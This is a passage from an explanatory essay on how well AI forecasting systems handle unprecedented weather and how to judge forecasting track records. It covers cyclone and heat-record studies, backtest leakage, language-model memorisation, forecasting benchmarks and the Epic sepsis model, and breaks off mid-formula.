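FourCastNet is an AI model that forecasts the global atmosphere in six-hour steps. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues asked whether FourCastNet could forecast the strongest cyclones after training only on weaker ones. Their data came from ERA5, a widely used reconstruction of past weather produced by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts.

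From the training data for 1979 to 2015, the researchers removed every snapshot in which sea-level pressure fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics. Lower pressure means a stronger cyclone, so this removed roughly those in Categories 3 to 5 on the five-step scale. It also removed a quarter of the data, which could have harmed the model by itself, so they made a control set of the same size by deleting random snapshots without strong cyclones. They trained five copies of the network on each set and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, defining Category 5 as pressure below 970 hPa in ERA5.

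The networks trained on the full set and on the control set forecast these storms fairly well, though their forecast storms were usually a little too weak. The networks trained without strong cyclones forecast pressures that barely fell below 980 hPa. When Sun and colleagues started a forecast from a storm already stronger than any tropical storm in the training data, these networks forecast that it would weaken.

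Hurricane Lee in 2023 shows how misleading such a forecast could be. Sun and colleagues ran 255 forecasts using slightly different starting conditions and multiple copies of the network. With no strong cyclones in the training data, all 255 had the storm weakening at first, and the predicted pressure stayed above 980 hPa for five days. A forecaster relying on them would have expected a moderate Category 3 storm, but Lee reached Category 5. Agreement among the runs did not make them reliable, because every network's training data lacked strong cyclones.

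The usual scores would not have revealed the problem either. The networks trained without strong cyclones did about as well as the others on global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of the Category 5 storms. Someone choosing between the networks by average accuracy could easily have picked one that fails in the worst storms.

Sun and colleagues tested only one model, partly because it took little compute to train. They expect other AI models to have the same weakness because those models learn in a similar way, but they have not tested this.

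### Learning from other regions

The reduced training set still contained pressures below 988 hPa, because Sun and colleagues had removed them only from the tropics and winter storms at middle latitudes can reach the same pressures. These storms didn't help the network, apparently because they work differently from tropical cyclones. They draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones draw theirs from the heat released when water condenses. Low pressure also goes with strong wind much more consistently in the tropics than farther north.

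Training on strong cyclones from one ocean did help networks forecast them in another. Sun and colleagues made two more training sets, one without strong cyclones in the western Pacific and one without them in the North Atlantic. Networks trained on these sets forecast that every Category 5 storm tested in the affected region would strengthen, often to well below 970 hPa. For three of the 13 western Pacific storms, they did about as well as networks trained on the full data. The remaining gap may come from having fewer strong cyclones in training, since the western Pacific had about half of those that the tropical cut removed.

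The same thing may have happened outside the laboratory. According to Messori and colleagues, the AI models GraphCast and AIFS forecast Dubai's extreme rainfall in 2024 up to eight days ahead, although the rainfall was about twice the regional maximum in the training data. In a follow-up, Sun's group attributes this success to similar storms from other regions in the training data.

*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) reports a more hopeful result. StormGen's developers trained the program, which generates rainstorms, without 96 storm windows that combined unusual duration and intensity, including Hurricane Harvey. StormGen then produced storms in the withheld range. But the developers had set it to generate from an extreme-storm regime and had given it each storm's initial rainfall, so the result doesn't show that it could forecast a storm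 like Harvey from ordinary weather a week earlier.

### Record heat, cold and wind

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested forecasts of real heat, cold and wind records on land outside Antarctica. They counted a record whenever temperature or wind speed went beyond every ERA5 value for the same place and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. By this definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. The counts are large because each grid cell and time counts separately, so one heatwave can produce many records.

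Zhang and colleagues compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. All four are deterministic, meaning they give one value rather than a range. The AI models were mostly more accurate over 2020 as a whole, but HRES had smaller errors for record-breaking heat, cold and wind at nearly all lead times (how far ahead the forecast looks), especially short ones. The AI models also forecast too few records.

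The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to how far the weather exceeded the old record, as though each model's forecasts had a soft ceiling near the most extreme past value. The models also tended to err on the same events, so consulting all three doesn't provide three independent forecasts. Zhang and colleagues concluded that current AI models have a structural problem with extrapolation. They expected AI models that forecast a range of outcomes to share this problem, because those models are trained on the same historical data.

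### The forecaster's dilemma

Judging forecasts only on days when a record occurred creates a problem called the forecaster's dilemma. Suppose records occur on 10% of days. One forecaster always gives a 100% chance of a record, and another always gives 10%. The table shows their Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Forecast | Record days only | All days |
|---|---|---|
| Always 100% | 0 | 0.90 |
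| Always 10% | 0.81 | 0.09 |

The first forecaster looks perfect when only record days are counted, because her false alarms all fall on other days. Anyone who used the left-hand column to choose between the forecasters would therefore pick the worse one.

Selecting extreme outcomes also makes single-value forecasts look as if they have a ceiling. Suppose the best information available for a certain kind of day gives a bell curve of possible temperatures with a mean of 38°C and a standard deviation of 2°C. A perfect forecast of the mean is 38°C every time, and over all such days its average error is zero. If the old record is 40°C, the errors on the hottest days look like this:

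| Days hotter than | Average temperature on those days | Average shortfall of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 40°C | 41.1°C | 3.1°C |
| 42°C | 42.7°C | 4.7°C |
| 44°C | 44.6°C | 6.6°C |

Even when the forecast is as good as possible, the shortfall grows steadily with the margin. Van Velthoven and colleagues raise this against Zhang and colleagues' conclusion, and it is a good objection because the errors would grow whether or not there was a ceiling.

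But it doesn't explain why HRES did better. If a physics-based run were a random draw from the same bell curve, it would also average 38°C on those days and fall short by as much. HRES must therefore have had better information, forecast extremes too readily, or benefited from the way the test chose and measured records.

Zhang and colleagues took precautions against the dilemma. They checked how many of the forecast records occurred and how many of the records that occurred had been forecast, and HRES did better on the two measures combined. HRES also did better than an operational version of GraphCast in cases where both had forecast a record, a comparison that avoids selecting cases by their outcome. Overforecasting is therefore unlikely to explain all of HRES's lead.

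How the records were measured is a bigger concern. Zhang and colleagues used ERA5 to pick the records and score the main AI models, but they scored HRES against HRES-fc0, the estimate of the atmosphere at the start of each HRES forecast. Researchers often do this to avoid penalising a model for differences between the datasets. But HRES-fc0 was slightly less extreme than ERA5 for the heat and cold records, so HRES had a slightly easier target. When Zhang and colleagues used HRES-fc0 both to pick the records and to score the operational AI models, HRES still outperformed them.

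Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid with forecasts two days ahead. For heat and cold records chosen from ERA5, all three AI models had smaller errors than HRES when scored against ERA5, but HRES had the smallest errors when the same forecasts of the same events were scored against HRES-fc0. For observed wind records, HRES had smaller errors than the AI models with either dataset. The case against deterministic AI models is therefore stronger for wind than for temperature.

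### Misses and false alarms

*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026), by Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, compared three deterministic AI models with HRES on record-breaking weather from 2022. The team started all four models from the same kind of analysis and scored them against it. HRES tended to do best on days when a record occurred, but the AI models generally did better on scores that cover all days and give more weight to extremes.

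The AI models lost points mostly by missing records, and HRES mostly through false alarms. Biegert and colleagues traced the differences in score mainly to miscalibration, and much less to how well the models distinguished record days from ordinary ones. Correcting the forecast values might therefore remove much of the difference, though someone would have to fit the correction on past forecasts and test it on new ones.

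Scores that cover all days aren't neutral either. A threshold-weighted version of squared error penalizes a false alarm three times as much as a miss of the same size, which favours models that rarely forecast extremes. If the record is 40°C, the penalty is 1 point for forecasting 39°C when the outcome is 41°C, and 3 points for forecasting 41°C when the outcome is 39°C.

The right balance between missed extremes and false alarms depends on what the user will do with the forecast. Messori and colleagues describe a study of the economic value of HRES and AIFS, ECMWF's AI model. HRES was more valuable where protection was cheap compared with the possible loss, because it caught more extremes, while AIFS was more valuable where protection was expensive, because it raised fewer false alarms. If the hospital manager can put two extra nurses on call cheaply, she may prefer a forecast that warns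 too often. She'd probably prefer one with fewer false alarms if each warning meant cancelling a day of operations.

### AI ensembles beyond local records

An ensemble is a set of forecasts for the same time, produced with different starting conditions or random inputs. If 15 of 50 forecasts exceed the current record, the ensemble gives a 30% chance of a new one. Unlike a forecast of the mean alone, an ensemble can therefore show the chance of a new record even when its average is below the current one.

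Researchers often score ensembles with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), defined as

CRPS(F, x) = ∫ [F(z) − 1{x ≤ z}]² dz

Here x is the outcome and F(z) is the forecast probability of a value no higher than z. The term 1{x ≤ z} equals 1 if the outcome was no higher than z, and 0 otherwise. The CRPS adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold z, and lower is better. Suppose a forecast gives a 50% chance of 38°C and a 50% chance of 42°C. If the outcome is 42°C, F is 0.5 over the four degrees from 38 to 42, where a perfect forecast would have 0, so the CRPS is 4 × 0.5² = 1. It is also 1 if the outcome is 38°C. A forecast of 40°C with certainty scores 2 in both cases.

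Van Velthoven and colleagues start the integral at the old record to concentrate on record-breaking events. Days without a new record still count, because any probability placed above the old record adds to the score. If the old record in the example above is 40°C, the two-way forecast scores 0.5 whichever temperature occurs. The flat forecast scores 2 if the outcome is 42°C and 0 if it is 38°C, so it does worse on average.

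Van Velthoven and colleagues used this score to compare four AI ensembles with IFS-ENS, ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, over land in 2022. They defined records by place and calendar month from ERA5 data for 1979 to 2021. They then set thresholds further beyond each record, measured in standard deviations of that month's yearly extremes. For a place with a July record of 40°C and a standard deviation of 1.5°C, the threshold two standard deviations beyond the record is 43°C. The table shows how far the AI ensembles scored below IFS-ENS, from the weakest AI ensemble to the strongest.

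| | 2 days ahead | 10 days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Heat, at the old record | 18.0–34.4% | 1.9–10.1% |
| Heat, two units beyond it | 55.1–61.7% | 26.0–45.8% |
| Cold, at the old record | 33.7–40.6% | 8.9–16.8% |

The results for wind were mixed. In forecasts made two days ahead for winds at the old record, three of the AI ensembles scored 15.7% to 18.9% better than IFS-ENS, but the small GenCast-mini scored 29.1% worse. In forecasts made ten days ahead for winds two units beyond the record, WeatherNext 2 and U-Cast were nearly 5% worse than IFS-ENS, and only ArchesWeatherGen was still better.

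The figures for extreme heat rest on very few events, which makes them a weaker answer to Zhang and colleagues than they appear. Only 28 combinations of place and time went two units beyond the heat record, and neighbouring ones may belong to the same heatwave. Most of the data behind the scores, and most of the improvement, came from days without such heat. Even with the threshold set at the old record, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement in heat forecasts two days ahead came from cases where no record occurred, compared with 54% to 58% for the other three models.

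At two units beyond the record, three of the four AI ensembles had higher losses than IFS-ENS on the extreme heat that occurred. They still scored better overall because IFS-ENS had forecast such heat about eight times as often as it happened. Avoiding false alarms is valuable to a city that would otherwise open cooling centres unnecessarily, but it is a different skill from forecasting the heat that does occur.

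The evidence that AI models can forecast beyond a local record is stronger for cold than for heat. For cold that occurred two units beyond the record, all four AI ensembles had lower losses than IFS-ENS two days ahead. WeatherNext 2's average loss on those cases was 0.379°C, about half the 0.737°C of IFS-ENS. This comparison also includes more cases, 203, than the one for heat.

The choice of dataset also affected the results. When scored against HRES-fc0, three of the AI ensembles generally did worse than IFS-ENS at the old heat record, and their results improved at thresholds above it. WeatherNext 2's developers had adjusted it on HRES-fc0 data and started its forecasts from them, which may explain why it kept its advantage in overall temperature forecasts when the others lost theirs. Van Velthoven and colleagues also note that IFS-ENS may have scored lower because its climate differs slightly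 from that of ERA5, the dataset used to define the records. Part of the AI ensembles' growing lead in heat could come from this mismatch.

### Another test of heat records

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) also studied heat in 2022, but used a much finer grid and evaluated forecasts mainly against HRES-fc0. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records was 24% better than the physics-based ensemble's, and the score for WeatherGen, an operational version of GenCast, was 21% better.

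The share of records that every ensemble member missed is easier to interpret. Across lead times up to five days, 39% to 45% of observed records lay above all 50 members of the physics-based ensemble. The share was 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11% to 21% for WeatherGen. This measure covers only record days, so an ensemble could do well on it by forecasting records constantly, but the number of records the AI ensembles forecast was within about 6% of the number that occurred.

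The physics-based ensemble, by contrast, forecast too few records in this test. Van Velthoven and colleagues found that it forecast far too many extreme records in the same year. Both findings can be correct, because the first compares all records with HRES-fc0 and the second compares only the most extreme records with ERA5. A reader who saw only one of them would get the wrong idea of how to correct the ensemble.

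Wessel and colleagues found 622,799 heat records in ERA5 and 795,818 in HRES-fc0, with only 317,268 in common. Against ERA5, their AI ensembles no longer had a consistent advantage. They therefore checked the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations, whose readings contribute to both datasets but were not used directly to train the AI models. The AI ensembles again had an advantage, though a smaller one than at first. WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records was 10% better than the physics-based ensemble's at 72 hours and 19% better at 84 hours. All members of the AI ensembles missed about half of the station records, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics-based ensemble.

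Some of these events may not have been beyond the AI models' data. Wessel and colleagues defined records against the years 1979 to 2017, but according to Van Velthoven and colleagues, WeatherNext 2's training for 2022 ran through 2021. If a town broke its 1979 to 2017 heat record in 2019 and broke it again by a smaller margin in 2022, the test would count the 2022 event as a record even though the model had trained on a hotter day in the same town.

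Wessel and colleagues argue that the earlier comparison was unfair because deterministic AI models forecast a mean, while HRES is a single run of a physics-based model. They report that HRES was above the average of the physics-based ensemble in more than 80% of record cases. A run drawn at random from that ensemble would be above the average only about half the time, so HRES must also have differed from the ensemble in some other way, perhaps because of its finer grid. In their results, the AI ensembles were no worse than the physics-based one at forecasting record heat in 2022, though they acknowledge this doesn't show that AI models can extrapolate without limits.

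### Cyclone paths and cyclone winds

Temperature is easier to forecast than the winds near the centre of a cyclone because it changes smoothly over large areas. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) compared AI ensembles with IFS-ENS on 178 tropical cyclones in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*. They found that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, gave better probabilities for the storm's position than IFS-ENS in about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that met their criteria.

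FGN and GenCast both forecast peak winds that were too weak at short and medium lead times, while IFS-ENS stayed closer to the reference. Part of the reason may be their training data, ERA5, which underestimates the strongest cyclone winds. A model that reproduced ERA5 perfectly would then forecast winds that are too weak even for familiar storms, and better extrapolation would not fix that. An emergency planner could reasonably rely on FGN for a cyclone's track and on a physics-based model for its wind speed.

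Messori and colleagues found a similar split in their review of 73 peer-reviewed papers. AI models mostly do better on cyclone paths and ordinary temperature extremes, while physics-based models tend to do better on the intensity of extreme events. They conclude that physics-based models also have the advantage on record-breaking events, but only a handful of the papers deal with such events explicitly, and the most comprehensive of these is the study by Zhang and colleagues. The review appeared after the October 2026 replies but excluded preprints, so its conclusion about record-breaking events is not an independent rejection of those replies.

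### Hybrid models and physical constraints

Hybrid systems combine AI and physics-based models, for instance by using machine learning to correct a physics-based forecast. Messori and colleagues found that hybrids produced some of the largest and most consistent improvements in the literature. One group ran a regional physics-based model inside large-scale forecasts from Pangu-Weather, an AI model. During the July 2023 floods in northern China, this extended useful forecasts of 400 mm of rain from 3 to 8.5 days ahead. Most of these comparisons are with a physics-based model alone, so they don't show whether a hybrid would also beat the best AI ensemble.

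Wessel and colleagues corrected the physics-based ensemble with a simple statistical formula fitted to its forecasts from 2018 and 2019. This reduced the share of heat records that every member missed from 39–45% to 9–16%, about the same as for the AI ensembles. Most of the complete misses therefore came from errors that a forecaster could correct with two years of past forecasts. However, the corrected ensemble forecast records too often. Its Brier score for records three days ahead was 14% better than the uncorrected ensemble's, while the AI models' scores were 21% and 24% better.

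Another idea is to make an AI model respect physical laws. Sun and colleagues examined one such law in their cyclone experiment. Above the lowest layer of air, the inward push from the pressure difference in a cyclone should nearly balance the outward effects of the wind's curved path and the Earth's rotation:

g · ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + f·V

Here V is the wind speed around the centre, r is the distance from the centre, Z is the height of a given pressure surface, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and f depends on latitude. The networks trained without strong cyclones and those trained on the full data both produced forecasts that broke this balance to a similar degree within about 200 km of the centre. But the full-data networks forecast Category 5 storms much better, so the missing balance was probably not the main reason the other networks failed, and enforcing it might not help.

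Sun and colleagues see more promise in adding strong storms simulated by physics-based models to the training data. Zhang and colleagues suggest something similar for record-breaking weather. The AI model would then not have to extrapolate, but its forecasts would be only as good as the simulated storms. Developers would also have to place those storms in a realistic global atmosphere.

### Unprecedented in one place or everywhere

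The weather dispute settles less than the titles of the papers on either side suggest. AI models can forecast events beyond a local record, and the best AI ensembles often outperform a leading physics-based one on such events, most clearly for temperature. Someone who rejects such an ensemble because "AI can't extrapolate" will probably get a worse forecast of tomorrow's heat.

But a local record isn't necessarily new to a model trained on global data, because, as Van Velthoven and colleagues point out, it may resemble conditions elsewhere in that data. Conversely, an unfamiliar state of the atmosphere may not break any record. The studies of records in 2020 and 2022 therefore can't show how AI models handle weather that is unprecedented everywhere. The cyclone-removal experiment came closest to testing that, and FourCastNet failed. Whether the newer ensembles would also fail is unknown,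 and Wessel and colleagues recommend more experiments of this kind.

The same distinction matters to the hospital manager. A model trained only on her hospital's records has no example of a 40°C day. A model trained on hospitals in many countries may have thousands, and its forecast deserves more weight if those hospitals are like hers in the ways that matter. Middle-latitude storms didn't help FourCastNet with tropical cyclones because they had similar pressure but a different mechanism. Records from a city where nearly every home has air conditioning may be just as unhelpful for forecasting the effects of a 40°C day in a city where hardly any do.

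## How to read a model's track record

The manager may be unable to tell how closely the hospitals in a model's training data resemble hers, but she can check how well the model's forecasts have matched what happened. That record is good evidence only if the model had no information about the outcomes when it made the forecasts, and many published records don't meet this condition.

### Running a backtest

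A backtest tries out a forecasting method on past periods, as if their outcomes were not yet known. To backtest the arrivals model, an analyst picks a past date, say Friday, January 3, 2025. He fits the model to the records that existed that day, forecasts Monday's arrivals and notes the error. Then he moves forward a week, refits the model with the new records and forecasts the next Monday. Repeating this over a year of past dates gives him 52 forecasts.

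The hard part of a backtest is preventing leakage, which is the use of information that wasn't available at the time of the forecast. Suppose the model uses Monday's temperature to make a forecast on Friday. The hospital has only a weather forecast that day, so an analyst who enters the temperature recorded on Monday is testing an easier task than the real one. Revised figures, such as the CDC's flu data, cause leakage in the same way. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Enron, which in 2002 drastically changed its reported earnings for 1998 to 2001. Many databases no longer hold the original numbers, so a stock-picking model could avoid Enron in a backtest because of revised earnings that no investor could have seen in 2000.

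An average error means little without a simple baseline. If the model misses by 9 arrivals on average, and the average of recent Mondays misses by 10, the model improves the forecast by only one arrival. The average error can also hide the weeks that matter most. A model that misses by 7 in 50 weeks of the year and by 59 in the other two also has an average error of 9. *The New Quant* (2025), a survey of language models in finance, therefore recommends tests across different market regimes as well as tests that roll forward in time.

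A model can also do well in a backtest by chance if the analyst tries enough versions. If an analyst tries 20 worthless adjustments, and each has an independent 5% chance of looking like a significant improvement, the chance that at least one does is 64%. The analyst can guard against this by setting aside the most recent data and testing only the final chosen model on it, once.

### Random splits

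Many developers instead test a model by shuffling all the cases, training on most of them and testing on the rest. This is a fair test if the model will be used on cases from the same period and population, but it overstates how well the model will do on later cases.

Suppose average Monday arrivals rise by 2 each month for 24 months, and a model forecasts each month by repeating the figure from the closest month in its training data. If the analyst holds out a few months at random, an adjacent month is usually in the training data, so the error is about 2. If he trains the model on the first 18 months and tests it on the last six, the errors are 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12, which average 7. The manager will see this larger average error if nobody retrains the model for six months.

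Shuffling can also put nearly identical cases in both the training and test data, such as two days of one heatwave or two visits by one patient. The model can then score well by recognising a case it has almost seen before. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns of the same problem when related series overlap in time.

### Language models that remember the outcome

It takes an analyst minutes to refit the arrivals model to the data available in January 2025. Nobody can easily do the same with a large language model, which has been trained on text from later years. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) considers models that economists use to interpret statements by the US central bank. If a model trained on later commentary is given a statement from 2021 and forecasts rising inflation, the forecast may come from the statement or from what the training data revealed about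 later inflation.

According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), telling a language model to ignore what it learned after the cutoff doesn't work, because models can't reliably judge whether something they know dates from before or after it. A useful check is to give the model only a date and ask for the outcome. If it does well without any evidence to reason from, it is probably remembering the outcome.

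Stated knowledge cutoffs are approximate, so asking a model only about events after its cutoff does not guarantee that its training data excluded them. Developers publish these dates to tell users when answers may be out of date, and some cover only the main phase of training. Paleka and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 replied that it had no knowledge of any Biden–Xi meeting that year. When they changed the cutoff given in the prompt to November, it gave the correct date, November 15. They acknowledge that this might have been a guess, since newspapers in October had discussed a November visit. A model's release date is a safer limit, provided that nobody has since added recent facts to the standing instructions that accompany each question.

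### Search results that reveal the answer

Most forecasting systems built on language models search the web, and developers who backtest them usually restrict the search to pages dated before the question opened. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this restriction in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, using Google's date filter to retrieve about 100 pages for each of 393 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained later information that strongly pointed to the answer, and for 41% a page gave the answer outright. DuckDuckGo's filter did worse, at 81% and 55%.

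One question, opened in November 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The filter returned a missile database first published in 2017, which its owners had kept updating through 2023. It also returned a 2016 article with a "related articles" box that mentioned a launch in December 2023. Search rankings can leak later information more subtly. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020 and got results about American politics, because today's search engine ranks old pages using what has become important since.

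El Lahib and colleagues then measured the effect on 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025 for which Google had returned a page containing the answer. With only leak-free pages, the model's Brier score was 0.242, hardly better than the 0.25 it would have got by always saying 50%. With the pages that leaked most, its score was 0.108. All of these questions had a known leak, so the gap overstates the effect on an average question, but it is big enough to make a useless forecaster look excellent.

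Better filters let fewer later facts through. In *OracleProto* (2026), an audit found later facts in only 1.37% of 10,000 search results that had passed a filter. But if leaks are independent, a system that reads 50 such results per question still has about an even chance of seeing at least one leaked fact. That fact may have nothing to do with the question.

### Questions that give away their answers

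Even a model with no later knowledge can deduce some answers in a backtest, because the backtest includes only questions that have already been settled. Paleka and colleagues use the example of a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if a 2025 backtest includes the question, the answer must be no. Similarly, if a 2024 backtest includes "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?", the answer must be yes. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published set and 10% in another had this flaw.

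Questions written from news reports after the events have a different bias, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One such question was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a specific block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand, so the question itself suggests that the answer is yes. For one set of news-based questions, Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers could get more than 80% right by using such clues. To avoid the first bias, they recommend including a question only if every possible answer could be verified by the time of the test.

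They don't claim to have proved that any published result was inflated. A leak is a reason to doubt a backtest, but it doesn't show that the model has no skill.

### Forecasts of open questions

The most reliable test is to collect forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes and score them afterward. The outcomes can't be in the training data or the search results, and nobody can select questions by how they turned out. The manager can do this herself by saving each Friday's forecast where nobody can edit it and scoring it after the weekend.

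Some problems remain even when forecasts are saved before the questions resolve. The model may copy human forecasts it finds online, which would make a claim that it "matches humans" circular. Anyone who saves the forecasts of many systems and then publishes only the best reintroduces selection bias. And because forecasts can't be scored until the outcomes are known, most of the evidence concerns questions that resolve within months.

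### ForecastBench

The US-based Forecasting Research Institute runs a test of this kind called ForecastBench. It compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Each round has 250 "dataset" questions, generated from templates using data such as share prices and conflict statistics, and 250 "market" questions from prediction sites. When the test began in 2024, superforecasters clearly beat the best language model, which did about as well as the general public.

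The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The p-value for the leading system, from the company Cassi AI, was 0.41, and those for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. A high p-value means only that the data could not rule out equal accuracy, and a small sample can produce one even when a real gap exists. If these systems do match the superforecasters, they are presumably well ahead of the public.

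The human data are few and old. *The Copier Line* (Dominus 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the published data, counts 39 superforecasters who forecast once, in July 2024, and 57 market questions from that round that had resolved by August 2026. The newest systems answered none of the same questions. To compare them, the institute adjusts scores on market questions for difficulty by subtracting the Brier score of the market price on each question. The superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the market scored 0.1003, which gives −0.0173. Cassi's adjusted score was −0.0220 on later questions. Its lead of 0.0047 is much smaller than the uncertainty in either adjusted score.

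Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams and revise often. Good Judgment sells superforecasts, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection is sound. The institute itself says its comparison becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026.

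Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy the market prices that come with the questions. Most would have scored better by doing so. Dominus found that 442 of 527 entries scored worse than the market price, and none was clearly better after correcting for the number of tests. ForecastBench's own baseline models, which lack the research tools of the leading systems, scored 51.5 on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50. With the market price in the prompt, they scored 68.1, still below the 70.9 they would have scored by repeating it. Cassi scored 76.6 and the superforecasters 75.6, so copying alone can't explain Cassi's result. A buyer who hears that "AI matches superforecasters" should therefore ask which system did so and whether it was given a market price.

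### The Metaculus tournaments

Metaculus runs a stricter comparison, in which AI systems and its own Pro forecasters answer the same questions. It chooses the Pros for their records on the site and hides their forecasts from the AI systems. In spring 2026, the two groups had 99 questions in common, which resolved between January and May. According to Metaculus, typical tournament questions were how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing by mid-March.

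For a yes-or-no question that resolves yes, the score is 100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability), so a negative score means that the Pros did better. The team of the ten best bots averaged −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. If every question had been of this kind, the bots would have given what happened a probability about 18% lower than the Pros did in 2025, and about 1% lower in 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for summer 2026, with a p-value of 0.935. Four of the ten Pros still individually beat every bot.

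The Metaculus Cup is a more open contest with hundreds of entrants. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, an AI won one of these seasonal cups for the first time on September 5, 2026, and other AI systems came second and fifth. The questions covered about four months and included the price of Brent crude and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning bot, estimated that building it took him less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars.

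The cup is weaker evidence than the Pro comparison. The human entrants weren't necessarily the best available, and the scoring rewards whoever stays closest to the outcome for longest, which favours a program that can update at any hour. Luck also helps determine who comes first in a large field. Suppose ten questions all depend on one evenly balanced election. A forecaster who honestly says 50% each time gets a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. One who treats a single result as certain gets either 0 or 1, which is worse on average but beats the honest forecaster half the time. With enough entrants, someone who takes this gamble will usually finish near the top.

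Even so, the Pro tournaments make it hard to argue that people forecast short-term public events much better than the best AI systems do. A manager who dismisses such a system because they think computers can't judge politics would be relying on outdated results from 2025.

### What short questions leave untested

These tournaments contain few surprises. In the spring tournament, 67% of yes-or-no questions resolved no, and Metaculus instructs its own bots, in their standard prompt, to give extra weight to the status quo. On ForecastBench, about half the market questions have a market price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. The benchmark also includes questions about dates years away, but Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that the questions resolved so far are mostly short-term and rich in data.

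The usual scores barely change when a forecaster ignores rare events. Suppose a major hospital closure has a 5% chance each season, and one forecaster always says 0% while another always says 5%. If one closure happens in 20 seasons, their Brier scores are 0.0500 and 0.0475, a difference too small to notice in an average over hundreds of other questions. There is also a 74% chance that six seasons pass without a closure, in which case the forecaster who says 0% has a perfect record. The logarithmic score that Metaculus uses penalizes a forecast near 0% much more heavily, but only once the event has happened.

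Progress in AI is one field where the status quo has been a poor guide. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that top forecasters, human and AI, have underestimated it every year. One missed forecast proves little, and even repeated errors in the same direction may come from one large mistake about a single trend. The same essay reports that, about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as what would happen to the economy if a given party won. A manager who asks how many patients will come if the other hospital closes is asking a conditional question, and a model's good score on ordinary questions doesn't show that it can answer this one well.

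### The Epic sepsis model

Developers choose the data, the definition of success and the moment at which they score a forecast. Epic Systems, an American company whose software holds many hospitals' patient records, sold a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5.

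*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested a sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. At the alert level examined, the model flagged 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis.

Much of the gap came from timing. Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before sepsis began. When they included scores from the next three hours, the AUC rose to 0.80, within Epic's range. By then doctors may already have ordered tests and drugs, and the model uses those orders to calculate its score. Kamran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, found the same pattern in about 77,000 hospital stays. The model was largely detecting concern that doctors already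 had. Its AUC was 0.87 with scores from the whole stay, 0.62 with scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 with scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture.

Epic objected that the Michigan test left out the tuning that hospitals do before they use the model. It later released a new version and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients. The warnings could still be useful in some places despite the low AUC. Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned about 600 emergency patients in Cleveland to care with or without the model's alerts, which went to doctors and pharmacists. Patients in the alert group got antibiotics after 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others. The trial measured whether alerts sped up treatment in one department, not how well the scores rank patients across a hospital. A buyer needs to know both, preferably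 from tests done in her own wards by someone who doesn't sell the model.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

A disappointing record doesn't always mean that conditions have changed. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik and colleagues, 2020) describes a contest in which shift could hardly affect the results. The data came from a study that had followed 4,242 American families since a child's birth, with 12,942 variables up to age nine. Using these data, 160 teams predicted six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The organisers split the families at random, which was the right choice for this purpose because the test families then came from the same group and years as the training families.

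They scored each team by

R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from always predicting the training average)

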